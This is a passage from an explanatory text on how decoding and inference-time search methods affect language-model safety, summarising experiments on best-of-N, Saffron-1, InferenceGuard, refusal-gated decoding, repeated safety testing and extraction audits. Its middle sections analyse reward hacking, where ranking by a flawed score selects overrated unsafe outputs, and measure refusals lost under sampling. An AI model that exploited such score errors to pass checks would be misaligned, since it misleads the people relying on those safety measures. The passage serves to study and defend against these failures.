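where a lower value of $T_b$ gives more of the budget to the best prefixes. With a budget of 10 and $T_b = 0.2$, prefixes that score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 get seven, three and zero continuations. The formula involves no chance, but the continuations themselves are random samples. A comparison of Rebase with best-of-N is therefore a comparison of two random methods, and it can't show whether determinism makes outputs less safe.

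On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, Rebase reached 46.8% accuracy with 32 solutions per problem from the 7-billion-parameter model Llemma. Ordinary sampling reached 45.5% with 256 solutions and used about seven times as much computation. Both methods chose the answer by a vote weighted by the reward scores. Rebase's advantage came from the harder problems, and the two methods were about equal on the easiest ones.

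### The same methods applied to safety

In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking when they used these methods to prevent harmful responses. They generated text with Llama 3 8B and scored it with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. To make the test difficult, they forced every response to begin unsafely. They compared best-of-N, Rebase and a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before deciding where to search next.

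They measured computation in TFLOP, or trillions of arithmetic operations. At about 90 TFLOP, roughly 50% of responses were unsafe with best-of-N, 70% with Rebase and 80% with tree search. In another test, they varied how much each search explored. They call the beam method in this test standard beam search with the reward model, but don't say whether it sampled its candidates.

| Search | Exploration | Computation (TFLOP) | Unsafe responses |
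|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2 children per prefix | 122 | 78.1% |
| Beam search | 4 children per prefix | 320 | 56.2% |
| Tree search | No look-ahead | 81 | 90.6% |
| Tree search | 2 steps of look-ahead | 87 | 87.5% |

More exploration made the responses safer, but at a high price for beam search. Qiu and colleagues conclude that exploring more makes a search less efficient, which they call the exploration–efficiency dilemma. They define efficiency as

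$$\frac{\log(L/F)}{\text{unsafe rate}},$$

where $F$ is the computation used and $L$ is an upper limit on it. For beam search they set $L$ to 500 TFLOP, and efficiency fell from 1.80 to 0.80 as the number of children rose from two to four. The result depends on this choice. With a limit of 10,000 TFLOP, the same measurements give 5.6 for two children and 6.1 for four, so more exploration would look more efficient.

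Comparing unsafe rates and compute directly avoids the problem. The strongest existing method needed about 190 TFLOP to reduce the unsafe rate to 40%, while beam search with four children still had a rate of 56.2% at 320 TFLOP. So the disadvantage of beam search in this experiment doesn't depend on the formula.

However, the experiment was small. Qiu and colleagues used a tenth of HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts, and generated at most 32 tokens per response. All four rates in the table are multiples of 1/32, which suggests they used about 32 prompts. If so, the look-ahead in tree search changed the result for a single prompt. A response can also turn harmful, or turn into a refusal, after its first 32 tokens.

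### Why scoring every prefix is expensive

Qiu and colleagues blame the amount of computation the reward model requires. The reward model, Llama Guard 3 1B, has about an eighth as many parameters as the model that writes the response, so it needs roughly an eighth of the computation to process one token. But a search that considers eight possible next tokens has to score all eight, so scoring takes about as much computation as writing, even if the search reuses stored results for the prefix. Best-of-N scores each response only once, so it can generate more responses with the same total computation.

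They also point out that a question about safety has no single correct answer, so a search can't choose one by voting among its candidates, as methods for mathematics often do. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues also tested Rebase without voting, returning the solution with the highest reward, and it still beat best-of-N.

Another possible reason is that safety scores for short prefixes contain little information. A mathematics reward model scores a complete step of reasoning, whereas the first few words of a response may not reveal whether it will help with a harmful request. Qiu and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

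Their multifurcation reward model requires fewer calls than an ordinary one. An ordinary reward model takes a prefix with one candidate token attached and returns one score. The multifurcation model takes the prefix alone and returns a separate score for every possible next token, so one call replaces hundreds when many tokens are plausible.

They trained it by adapting Llama Guard 3 1B. First they used the original model to score every prefix in a collection of conversations, which gave about four million scores. They then trained the new model to predict each score one token earlier. If $M(h)_v$ is the predicted score for token $v$ after prefix $h$, and $R(hv)$ is the original model's score for the extended prefix, training reduces

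$$\left(M(h)_v - R(hv)\right)^2.$$

Training uses only the token that actually came next in the conversation, because scoring all the alternatives would take as much computation as before. Most predictions were within one point of the original score, on a scale from −10 to 10.

The search itself, Saffron-1, resembles ordinary beam search:

1. For each prefix in the beam, take the tokens that nucleus sampling would allow with a threshold of 0.8.
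2. Remove any token that never appeared in the training conversations, because the reward model's score for it would be arbitrary.
3. Score all the remaining tokens with one call per prefix.
4. Keep the $N$ extended prefixes with the highest scores.

The language model's probabilities matter only in step 1, which keeps the text coherent. After that, a token with probability 0.05 can be chosen over one with probability 0.70 if it scores better for safety. For the unsubscribe page, step 1 would allow both the quotation mark and the question mark, and a reward model that detected SQL injection would always select the question mark. With a threshold of 0.5, the question mark would never reach the reward model.

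### A deterministic search that beats best-of-N

None of the steps contains a random draw. Qiu and colleagues compared Saffron-1 with the other methods on the full HEx-PHI set and on 200 prompts from another collection, Ai2 Refusals. They gave each method about as much computation as best-of-32. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
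| No defence | 66.0 | 89.7 |
| Tree search | 43.5 | 79.4 |
| Rebase | 41.5 | 75.8 |
| Best-of-N | 28.5 | 58.2 |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5 | 40.9 |

The deterministic search did best, and Rebase, which samples its continuations, did much worse than best-of-N. This counts against the idea that determinism itself makes outputs unsafe. The search's ranking criterion and the compute needed for each score seem to matter more.

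The experiment still doesn't measure the effect of determinism by itself, because Saffron-1's reward model also takes less compute than those of its competitors. To isolate that effect, Qiu and colleagues would have had to run the same search with the same reward model but draw the surviving prefixes at random.

Saffron-1 became safer each time the beam was widened. On HEx-PHI, its unsafe rate fell from 82.7% at width 1 to 55.8% at width 8, 38.2% at width 32 and 33.6% at width 64, the largest tested. When the search ranks candidates by safety instead of likelihood, a wider beam gives it more chances to find a safe one.

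Qiu and colleagues' evidence about response quality consists of examples in which Saffron-1 varied its wording and sometimes offered support to a user who asked about suicide. A defence that retrains the model began 77% of its responses with the same refusal. The researchers acknowledge that their method protects only closed models. A company can build the search into its service, but someone who runs an open model can leave it out. Models that split text into tokens differently also need separate reward models.

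### When more candidates make the result worse

A search that ranks by a score looks for texts that score well, and some of these may not be safe. Suppose a prompt has a safe mass of 0.4, and the reward model gives safe responses a score of 0.99 and most unsafe ones a score of 0. But one draw in 1,000 is an unsafe response that happens to score 1. Best-of-N returns this response whenever it is among the candidates, so the result is safe with probability

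$$0.999^N - 0.599^N.$$

| Candidates | Result is safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 12 | 98.6% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

The best number of candidates is 12, and with 1,000 the result is safe less often than a single unchecked draw. With the accept-or-reject checker described earlier, more draws never raised the share of accepted programs that were vulnerable. A ranking is more sensitive to rare mistakes because it selects the text with the highest score, so a bad text that the reward model overrates enough is chosen however many good ones there are. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

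One way to limit the damage is to keep the output close to what the model would normally write. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, study how far best-of-N moves away from it. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable an output is under best-of-N than under the model alone. If $P_N$ is the distribution of best-of-N's outputs and $P$ is the model's, their bounds give

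$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_N \,\|\, P) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The right-hand side comes from ranking all possible outputs by score. Let $v$ be the share of the model's probability on outputs that score lower than a given one. For a single draw, $v$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, if we ignore ties. For the best of $N$ draws, its density is $Nv^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 Nv^{N-1}\log\left(Nv^{N-1}\right)dv = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

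The divergence between best-of-N and the original model is 0 for one candidate, about 2.5 for 32 and about 5.9 for 1,000. It is an average over outputs and doesn't depend on whether the score is right, so it can grow slowly even as an overrated response becomes much more likely. In the example, 1,000 candidates raise the probability of the overrated response from 0.1% to 63%.

### Coverage and the right number of candidates

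Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much the errors in a score can cost. Their bounds depend on two quantities. One is $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared error of the score over the model's own outputs. The other is coverage, which compares the model with some better way $P^*$ of choosing outputs:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P^*}\left[\frac{P^*(y)}{P(y)}\right].$$

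If $P^*$ is the model restricted to its safe completions, each safe completion is $1/q$ times as likely under $P^*$ as under the original model, so $C = 1/q$. This is 2.5 in Tree 2, 4 in Tree 1, and 100 for a prompt with a safe mass of 0.01. A larger $C$ means that the model covers the good outputs less well, despite what the name of $C$ suggests.

Huang and colleagues prove that when $C$ is 16 or more, no method can avoid a worst-case loss of about $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, however much computation it uses. For a safe mass of 0.01 and an $\varepsilon^2$ of 0.001, as in the example above, this is about 8 percentage points, so even a fairly accurate score can leave a noticeable risk when the model rarely writes safe code.

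For best-of-N with scores between 0 and 1, the loss is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

As $N$ grows, the left term falls because the candidates are more likely to include a good output, and the right term rises because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss does grow like the right term, so the rise is not just a weakness of the proof. Even with the best choice of $N$, the loss can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, then $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is about 0.046.

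Best-of-N does better when $P^*$ doesn't have to raise the probability of any single output much. This is the case when a developer only wants a safe completion, since $P^*$ raises the probability of every safe completion by the same factor, $1/q$. Best-of-N then comes close to the best possible loss if $N$ is about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/q$, ignoring constants. In the example, this gives roughly 9 candidates, while the best number is 12. If the safe mass were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the best number would be about 44. A developer usually doesn't know the safe mass or the error for a given prompt, so the right number is hard to choose in advance.

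*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as the number of candidates grows, their true quality either keeps moving in one direction or has a single best point, which the paper calls the hacking threshold. The result holds for best-of-N and for a variant that draws a random number of candidates. So once true quality starts to fall, generating more candidates won't bring it back. To detect the fall, the developer needs a measure of safety other than the score used to choose among them.

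### Choosing less greedily

Huang and colleagues propose a method called inference-time pessimism, which doesn't always take the highest score. It aims to draw from the distribution

$$P_\beta(y) = P(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $r(y)$ is the score and $\lambda$ is a number that makes the probabilities sum to one. A larger $\beta$ keeps the result closer to the model. The method works in three steps:

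1. Draw $N$ outputs and use their scores to estimate $\lambda$.
2. Draw new outputs one at a time. Accept each at random, with a probability proportional to the value of the maximum in the formula.
3. Return the first accepted output. If none of $N$ outputs passes, return one more draw without checking it.

In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, the overrated response becomes 2.6 times as likely as under the model, so the method returns it in about 0.26% of runs. The result is safe 99.7% of the time, which is better than best-of-N at its best. More draws make the method follow the formula more closely but don't make the overrated response more likely. With best-of-N, that response can become almost $N$ times as likely as under the model.

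Randomness helps here because it limits how far one wrong score can change the output, which is a different reason from the one in the original argument about beam search. The method would still fail if the reward model gave high scores to most unsafe responses, or if $\beta$ were far too small.

Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a reward model that often made mistakes on them. The accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as they added candidates, even though the scores of the chosen answers kept rising. Accuracy didn't fall like this with inference-time pessimism, but $\beta$ still needed tuning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-N on GSM8K, while its pessimistic version of best-of-N, called caution, kept improving with more candidates. These experiments measured correct answers, so they show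 that over-optimisation happens in practice but not how quickly it would make code or chat responses unsafe.

### A guarantee of safety

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) claim a much stronger result. Their method, InferenceGuard, doesn't retrain the model and is meant to produce safe responses "almost surely", which in mathematics means with probability one.

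Instead of a reward, they use a cost model, which assigns a cost to harmful text as the response grows. Each response has a safety budget $d$, and the search keeps track of how much is left. If $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, the remaining budget is

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

With a budget of 10, a response that has already used 7 can add a continuation that uses 2 but not one that uses 5. The theory assigns an infinite penalty to any response that uses up its budget and scores the others by helpfulness.

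If the best way of choosing tokens has a finite average penalty, it stays within the budget with probability one, because any method with a chance of using up the budget has an infinite average penalty. Ji and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions on the costs, a search can still find this best method when it works with the model's internal states instead of the text.

The guarantee relies on several assumptions:

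- "Safe" means that the total from the cost model stays within the budget. If the cost model gave no cost to SQL injection, the vulnerable line for the unsubscribe page would count as safe.
- At least one way of choosing tokens must always stay within the budget. The theorem can't help with a prompt for which no such choice exists.
- Costs can't be negative, so that later text can't make up for earlier harm. The average costs that Ji and colleagues report are often negative, so their cost model doesn't seem to satisfy this.
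- The search must find the best way of choosing tokens, which no practical search can ensure.

The practical version is another beam search that samples its continuations, and it replaces the infinite penalty with a large number. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, penalises those that use up the budget, keeps the best quarter and repeats. If none is within the budget, it samples again and blocks the tokens that the failed continuations used at the same positions. A small extra network, the critic, can predict whether a prefix will stay within the budget.

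Ji and colleagues tested two seven-billion-parameter models, Alpaca, which had no safety training, and Beaver, which did, on prompts from the safety-testing collection PKU-SafeRLHF. For a fair comparison, they also applied the same budget rule to best-of-N and an ordinary reward-guided beam search. The table gives the percentage of responses within the budget. For these two methods, it shows results with the largest number of candidates tried.

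| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.5 | 75.9 |
| Best-of-N | 65.7 | 97.8 |
| Beam search | 61.8 | 97.4 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1 | 99.7 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0 | 100 |

About 9% of Alpaca's responses still went over the budget, so the theoretical guarantee does not hold in practice. With Alpaca, the critic version took 71 seconds per response, compared with 1.1 seconds for the model alone.

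The same cost model guided the search and scored the results. A score of 100% therefore shows that every response was within the budget according to that model, but a separate judge might still find some of them harmful. Useless text can also stay within the budget. One competing method kept 98.4% of Beaver's responses within it, but its average helpfulness score was close to zero, compared with 5.8 for Beaver alone.

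Best-of-N and beam search did about equally well here, in contrast to the results of Qiu and colleagues. For Beaver, both took about 40 seconds to reach 97%, and beam search's responses scored higher for helpfulness. This beam search scored its prefixes less often, only once every 32 tokens, which fits the explanation that frequent scoring makes such searches inefficient. The prompts were also easier, because nobody forced the responses to begin unsafely. Ji and colleagues leave such attacks to future work and say they still need to examine whether their guarantee would hold.

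## When the most likely answer is the safe one

In Tree 2, the most probable completion is vulnerable and a random draw is safe 40% of the time. If we swap the labels, sampling becomes the riskier method. Suppose a chat model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.6 and gives harmful instructions with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding always refuses, but a random draw gives the instructions 40% of the time. Safety training is meant to make refusal the most likely reply to such requests, so this situation should be common in chat models.

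Howard and colleagues measured how often a model that refuses a prompt under greedy decoding fails to refuse it when its reply is sampled. They tested seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 prompts from three public test sets. A safe model should refuse 1,300 of these prompts and answer the other 1,350. Under greedy decoding, each model refused between 1,107 and 1,313 prompts. For each prompt a model had refused, they sampled ten replies from it at three temperatures. They used a vote of three classifier models to decide whether a reply was a refusal.

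| Temperature | Greedy refusals kept, average | Lowest and highest result | Prompts with a coherent non-refusal in ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96.8% | 94.0–99.7% | 3.2–17.2% |
| 1.5 | 95.1% | 90.6–98.6% | 5.9–25.8% |
| 2.0 | 91.9% | 84.0–97.9% | 14.5–38.2% |

The averages and the results next to them cover 21 combinations of a model and a test set, and the last column gives the range over the seven models. A temperature of 2.0, the highest that OpenAI allows, is unusual. Llama 3.1 with its standard nucleus threshold gave nearly all incoherent replies at 2.0, so Howard and colleagues had to use a different truncation method for it. The results at 1.0 are a better guide to ordinary use, and even at that temperature one model gave at least one coherent non-refusal for about a sixth of the prompts it refused under greedy decoding.

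### Losses concentrate in particular prompts

At temperature 2.0, sampling lost 8.1% of greedy refusals on average. If every prompt had this chance of losing its refusal on each draw, about 57% of prompts ($1 - 0.919^{10}$) would lose it at least once in ten draws. The observed shares were only 14.5% to 38.2%, which suggests that some prompts lose their refusals often, while most lose them rarely or never.

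This gap also arises partly because the averages count an incoherent reply as a lost refusal, while the last column includes only coherent non-refusals. Howard and colleagues report the two kinds of loss separately for Qwen2.5-7B, on the harmful prompts that it refused under greedy decoding. At temperature 2.0, 6.2% of its replies were coherent non-refusals and 1.2% were incoherent or impossible to classify. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a coherent non-refusal, a 6.2% rate would lead to at least one in ten draws for about 47% of prompts. The observed figure was 25%, so the losses do seem to be concentrated in certain prompts. Within those prompts, roughly one draw in four was a non-refusal.

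Sampling mostly changed the wording of Qwen2.5's refusals rather than whether it refused. Under greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals on one set of harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I". As the temperature rose from 1.0 to 2.0, the share of replies with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, but coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Refusals in less common wording made up most of the rest of the change. The probability of refusing is therefore much higher than the probability of any one refusal, just as the probability of safe code in response to a programming prompt can be spread over many ways of writing it.

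Counting only the prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding also makes sampling look worse than it is overall, because it leaves out the prompts where sampling can add refusals. Howard and colleagues also measured the refusal rate across all 1,300 prompts that a model should refuse. When they switched from greedy decoding to sampling at temperature 2.0, the rate fell by about 3 percentage points on average, and it rose in two of the 21 combinations.

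In a second study, *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found no overall increase in compliance at higher temperatures. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. The models refused less consistently at higher temperatures, but full compliance was least common at 1.0, where it made up 3.0% of replies. Larsen suggests that some replies at that temperature may have been too incoherent to address the request.

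Losing a refusal is not always harmful, because the reply may be harmless and some of the prompts were harmless to begin with. When a model's answer under greedy decoding was harmless, sampling at temperature 2.0 produced a harmful one in only 0.7% to 1.4% of draws. The classifiers also add uncertainty. Three of the researchers labelled 50 replies by hand and agreed with the classifier panel on 45. The panel had counted the other five as refusals, but most of the researchers had not.

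### A greedy decision followed by random text

Howard and colleagues propose a remedy called refusal-gated decoding. It uses greedy decoding to decide whether to refuse, and sampling to write the answer if the model doesn't refuse:

1. Process the prompt and store the results, so that the model does not have to read it twice.
2. Generate a reply greedily, and after each token compare the text so far with a list of known refusal openings.
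3. If the text no longer matches any opening, discard it and sample an ordinary reply from the original prompt.
4. If the text still matches when the reply ends or reaches the length limit, return this greedy refusal.

The greedy probe continues only while the reply could still match an opening on a list of refusals. For example, it continues after "I", which could be the start of "I cannot", but stops after a token or so if the reply begins with "Sure". The list combines common refusal phrases with openings learned separately for each model. A learned opening was included only if at least 98% of the training replies that began with it were refusals.

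Since the method discards the probe before sampling, the final answer has the same distribution as if the probe had never run. On prompts that the models answered, the probe averaged 1.4 to 3.1 tokens and increased the median waiting time by 2.2% to 4.3%. Generating a full greedy reply first would have nearly doubled the wait.

At temperature 2.0, the method kept 98.3% of greedy refusals, compared with 91.9% for ordinary sampling. The share of prompts with a coherent non-refusal in ten draws fell from 14.5–38.2% to 1.5–11.9%. At temperature 1.0, ordinary sampling already kept an average of 96.8% of greedy refusals, and the method raised this to 98.6%.

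Another option is to screen prompts with a separate classifier and use greedy decoding for any that look harmful. Two such classifiers kept about as many refusals as refusal-gated decoding but were far less selective. On one test set, they applied greedy decoding to up to 77% of the prompts that a model would have answered. Refusal-gated decoding left at least 98.1% of such prompts to ordinary sampling. Unlike a search guided by a safety score, it also needs no second model while it runs.

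Most of the remaining losses come from refusals with an unlisted opening. For Qwen2.5, the gate missed 20% of greedy refusals, but the model usually refused again when sampled, so the final loss was 4.3%. For Llama 3.1, the gate missed only 2.5%, but sampling turned 40% of those into non-refusals, for a final loss of 1.1%. The missed refusals often changed the subject, objected to the request or refused in unusual words. Few began by agreeing to help and declined later.

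A variant of the method predicts the greedy decision from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and skips the probe when the prediction is confident. This variant added at most 0.5% to the median wait, but for six of the seven models the researchers computed the internal states in advance and did not count that time.

The method preserves a model's greedy decisions, whether or not they are good. The gate offers no protection when greedy decoding answers a harmful request, and it makes the refusal permanent when greedy decoding refuses a harmless one. At temperature 2.0, models with the gate answered 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points fewer of the prompts they should have answered than models with ordinary sampling did.

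The same design would backfire on the unsubscribe page. The greedy choice there is the quotation mark, so fixing that choice and sampling the rest would lead to a pasted address on every run. A greedy gate is useful for refusals because safety training has usually made the safe decision the most probable one. We have no similar evidence that training has done this for secure code.

### Testing a system that samples

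Many safety tests generate one reply per prompt. If the test uses greedy decoding but the deployed system samples, the test can understate or overstate the risk. It would rate every prompt in Howard and colleagues' refusal sets as safe, including those that produced a non-refusal in ten draws. For the unsubscribe page, it would report a vulnerability, which is correct for greedy decoding but leaves out the 40% of draws that take the safe branch.

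Larsen estimated that a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matches the majority result of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. These figures overstate how reliable a single reply is, because it is one of the five. A majority is also the wrong standard for rare failures. If a model refuses four times and complies once, the majority result is a refusal, although the model may comply with a fifth of such requests.

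When a test finds no failures at all, the number of draws limits what we can conclude. If a prompt fails with probability $f$ on each draw, we can set $(1-f)^n$, the chance of no failure in $n$ draws, to 5%. Solving for $f$ gives

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is the highest failure rate that we can't rule out with 95% confidence.

| Draws without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
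|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested how much this matters in practice. They sent each of 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench to two models five times, then 150 times in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
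| Unsafe replies, 5 draws | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe replies, 150 draws | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 5 draws | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 150 draws | 1,554 | 290 |

Because the test had thousands of prompts, five draws per prompt were enough to measure the average failure rate, but too few to find every prompt that can fail. Of the 4,923 prompts for which Qwen gave no unsafe reply in five draws, 790 led to an unsafe reply in the longer run.

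These results also show that failures are concentrated in certain prompts, as in Howard and colleagues' experiment. Qwen never failed on 73% of its prompts. If every prompt had failed 7.5% of the time, about 1,850 would have failed within five draws and practically all within 150.

Some of the newly found failures may be errors by the automated judge. One of the researchers also scored 200 replies and disagreed with about 19% of the judge's failure labels. With 150 replies per prompt, a single mistake is enough to put a safe prompt on the list.

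The longer run required about 854,000 replies per model. To reduce that number, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a small model to predict which of the apparently safe prompts were most likely to fail, using their wording and the results of the first five draws on other prompts. Testing only the top tenth of its ranking would have found 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random tenth. For Qwen, choosing the prompts most similar to known failures worked almost as well.

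Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate such failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), about 5.5% of replies failed at temperature 0, and the rate rose with temperature. A failure at temperature 0 is easier to find than a rare sampled one, but every user who sends the same prompt is likely to get it.

### Beam search as an auditing tool

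Measuring rare events by sampling takes a lot of compute. Beam search takes much less when the event is a language model reproducing the parts of its training data it has memorised, which can include private information or copyrighted books. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* measures how likely a model is to reproduce a training passage when given the passage's opening. In the experiments, the prompt was 50 tokens from the passage, and the target was the next 50.

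The usual test generates one greedy continuation and checks whether it matches the target exactly. This misses passages that the model would often reproduce when sampled. The product rule gives the probability of an exact copy in one pass through the text. But a copy with a changed comma raises the same concerns, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are over $10^{12}$ ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token passage.

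Random sampling can estimate the total probability of all near copies, but it takes about 100,000 continuations per passage to reliably estimate a probability of 0.1%, the lowest the study counts as a risk. Testing 10,000 passages would take a billion continuations.

The search replaces these draws with a calculation:

1. At each step, allow only the 40 most probable next tokens after each prefix and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. This matches a common sampling method called top-k.
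2. Keep the 20 most probable prefixes, as in ordinary beam search.
3. After the last token, keep all of the up to 800 continuations instead of cutting them back to 20.
4. Select those that differ from the target by at most five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens, and add up their probabilities.

If $F$ is the set of near copies that the search finds and $P_{40}$ is the probability under this sampling method, then

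$$\sum_{y \in F} P_{40}(y \mid x) \le P_{40}(\text{any near copy} \mid x).$$

The left-hand side is a lower bound because it includes the exact probability of each near copy the search found but leaves out any it missed. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the bound was about 0.01, which was 89% of an estimate from 10,000 samples. Drawing 20 samples at random produced no copies.

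Beam search works well here because nearly every token in a memorised text has to be probable. For 50 tokens to have a combined probability of 0.1%, their probabilities must average about 0.87 (as a geometric mean), and at most nine of them can differ from the model's top choice. Such a text is unlikely to drop out of the beam. If its total probability is at least 5%, a beam of 20 is certain to keep it, by the same counting argument used to find the required width for Tree 1. Beam search also tends to fill up with near-duplicates, which crowds out safe programs but is useful here because the purpose of the audit is to count near-duplicates.

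For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with known training data, the study compared four ways of testing 10,000 passages from Wikipedia.

| Test | Passages found |
|---|---|
| Greedy, exact copy | 0.61% |
| Greedy, near copy | 1.62% |
| Probability of an exact copy | 1.42% |
| Beam search, near copies | 2.57% |

On 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training data ended, the rates stayed near zero, so the method was not just finding predictable text. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, counting near copies added 1,606 passages to those found by the exact test. For 1,289 of these, an exact copy had zero probability under top-k sampling. Some near copies differed from the original by as little as a space after a dash.

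A result of zero does not prove that a passage is safe. The model might produce it in many variants, each too improbable to stay in the beam. This also limits the method's use for auditing code for flaws. An auditor would need a way to recognise every vulnerable program, and the search would need to find most of their total probability. SQL injection can appear in very different programs, so a beam full of near-identical drafts might account for only a small part of that probability.

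### Why temperature zero can still vary

Repeatable output lets a developer reproduce a reported failure, fix it and check that it is gone. Beam search and greedy decoding are deterministic by definition, but on a real server the same prompt can produce different texts even at temperature zero.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds a huge number of terms this way to compute each token's score.

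Rounding causes variation between runs only when the order of addition changes. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, servers process several requests together in a batch, and the order depends on the batch's shape. The resulting differences affect only the last digits of the scores, but they can change the top token when two scores are nearly equal. After that, the two runs have different prefixes and can diverge further.

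*The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports a similar explanation by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The calculation may give identical results every time for the same batch, but a user cannot control which other requests are in the batch. Fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed controls only how the program draws tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also finds that greedy decoding is not always repeatable, even with a fixed seed.

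*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of greedy decoding with Qwen3-8B. A prompt run in a batch of eight identical copies produced a different text than when run alone, with the first difference at token 58. Batches of 32 and 128 produced the same text as the prompt run alone. The test used only one prompt, so it shows that such differences happen but not how often.

In Larsen's data, five greedy runs produced exactly the same text for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The verdict on whether the model had refused changed much less often than the text, for 5.1% and 9.2% of prompts respectively. Some of those changes, including at least 9 of Qwen's 81, occurred because the judge, another language model, gave different verdicts on identical replies. Howard and colleagues also found that greedy output varied when they used their gate. For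 23 prompts, the greedy probe began differently from the greedy reply they had recorded earlier, and the gate missed the refusal.

This variation is no substitute for sampling, because rounding can reverse a choice only when two tokens are almost tied. In the unsubscribe example, the quotation mark is much more likely than the question mark, so greedy decoding would take the vulnerable branch on any server. If the two were almost equally likely, the same prompt could give secure code in one batch and vulnerable code in the next, and a developer who tested it once would see only one of them.

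*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes two ways to make a server's output repeatable, both with some loss of speed. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, but this reduces the number of requests a server can handle. The LLM-42 project keeps the fast calculations, checks the tokens afterwards and redoes any that fail. It does this only for requests that need repeatable output, so the extra computation is roughly proportional to their share of the traffic.
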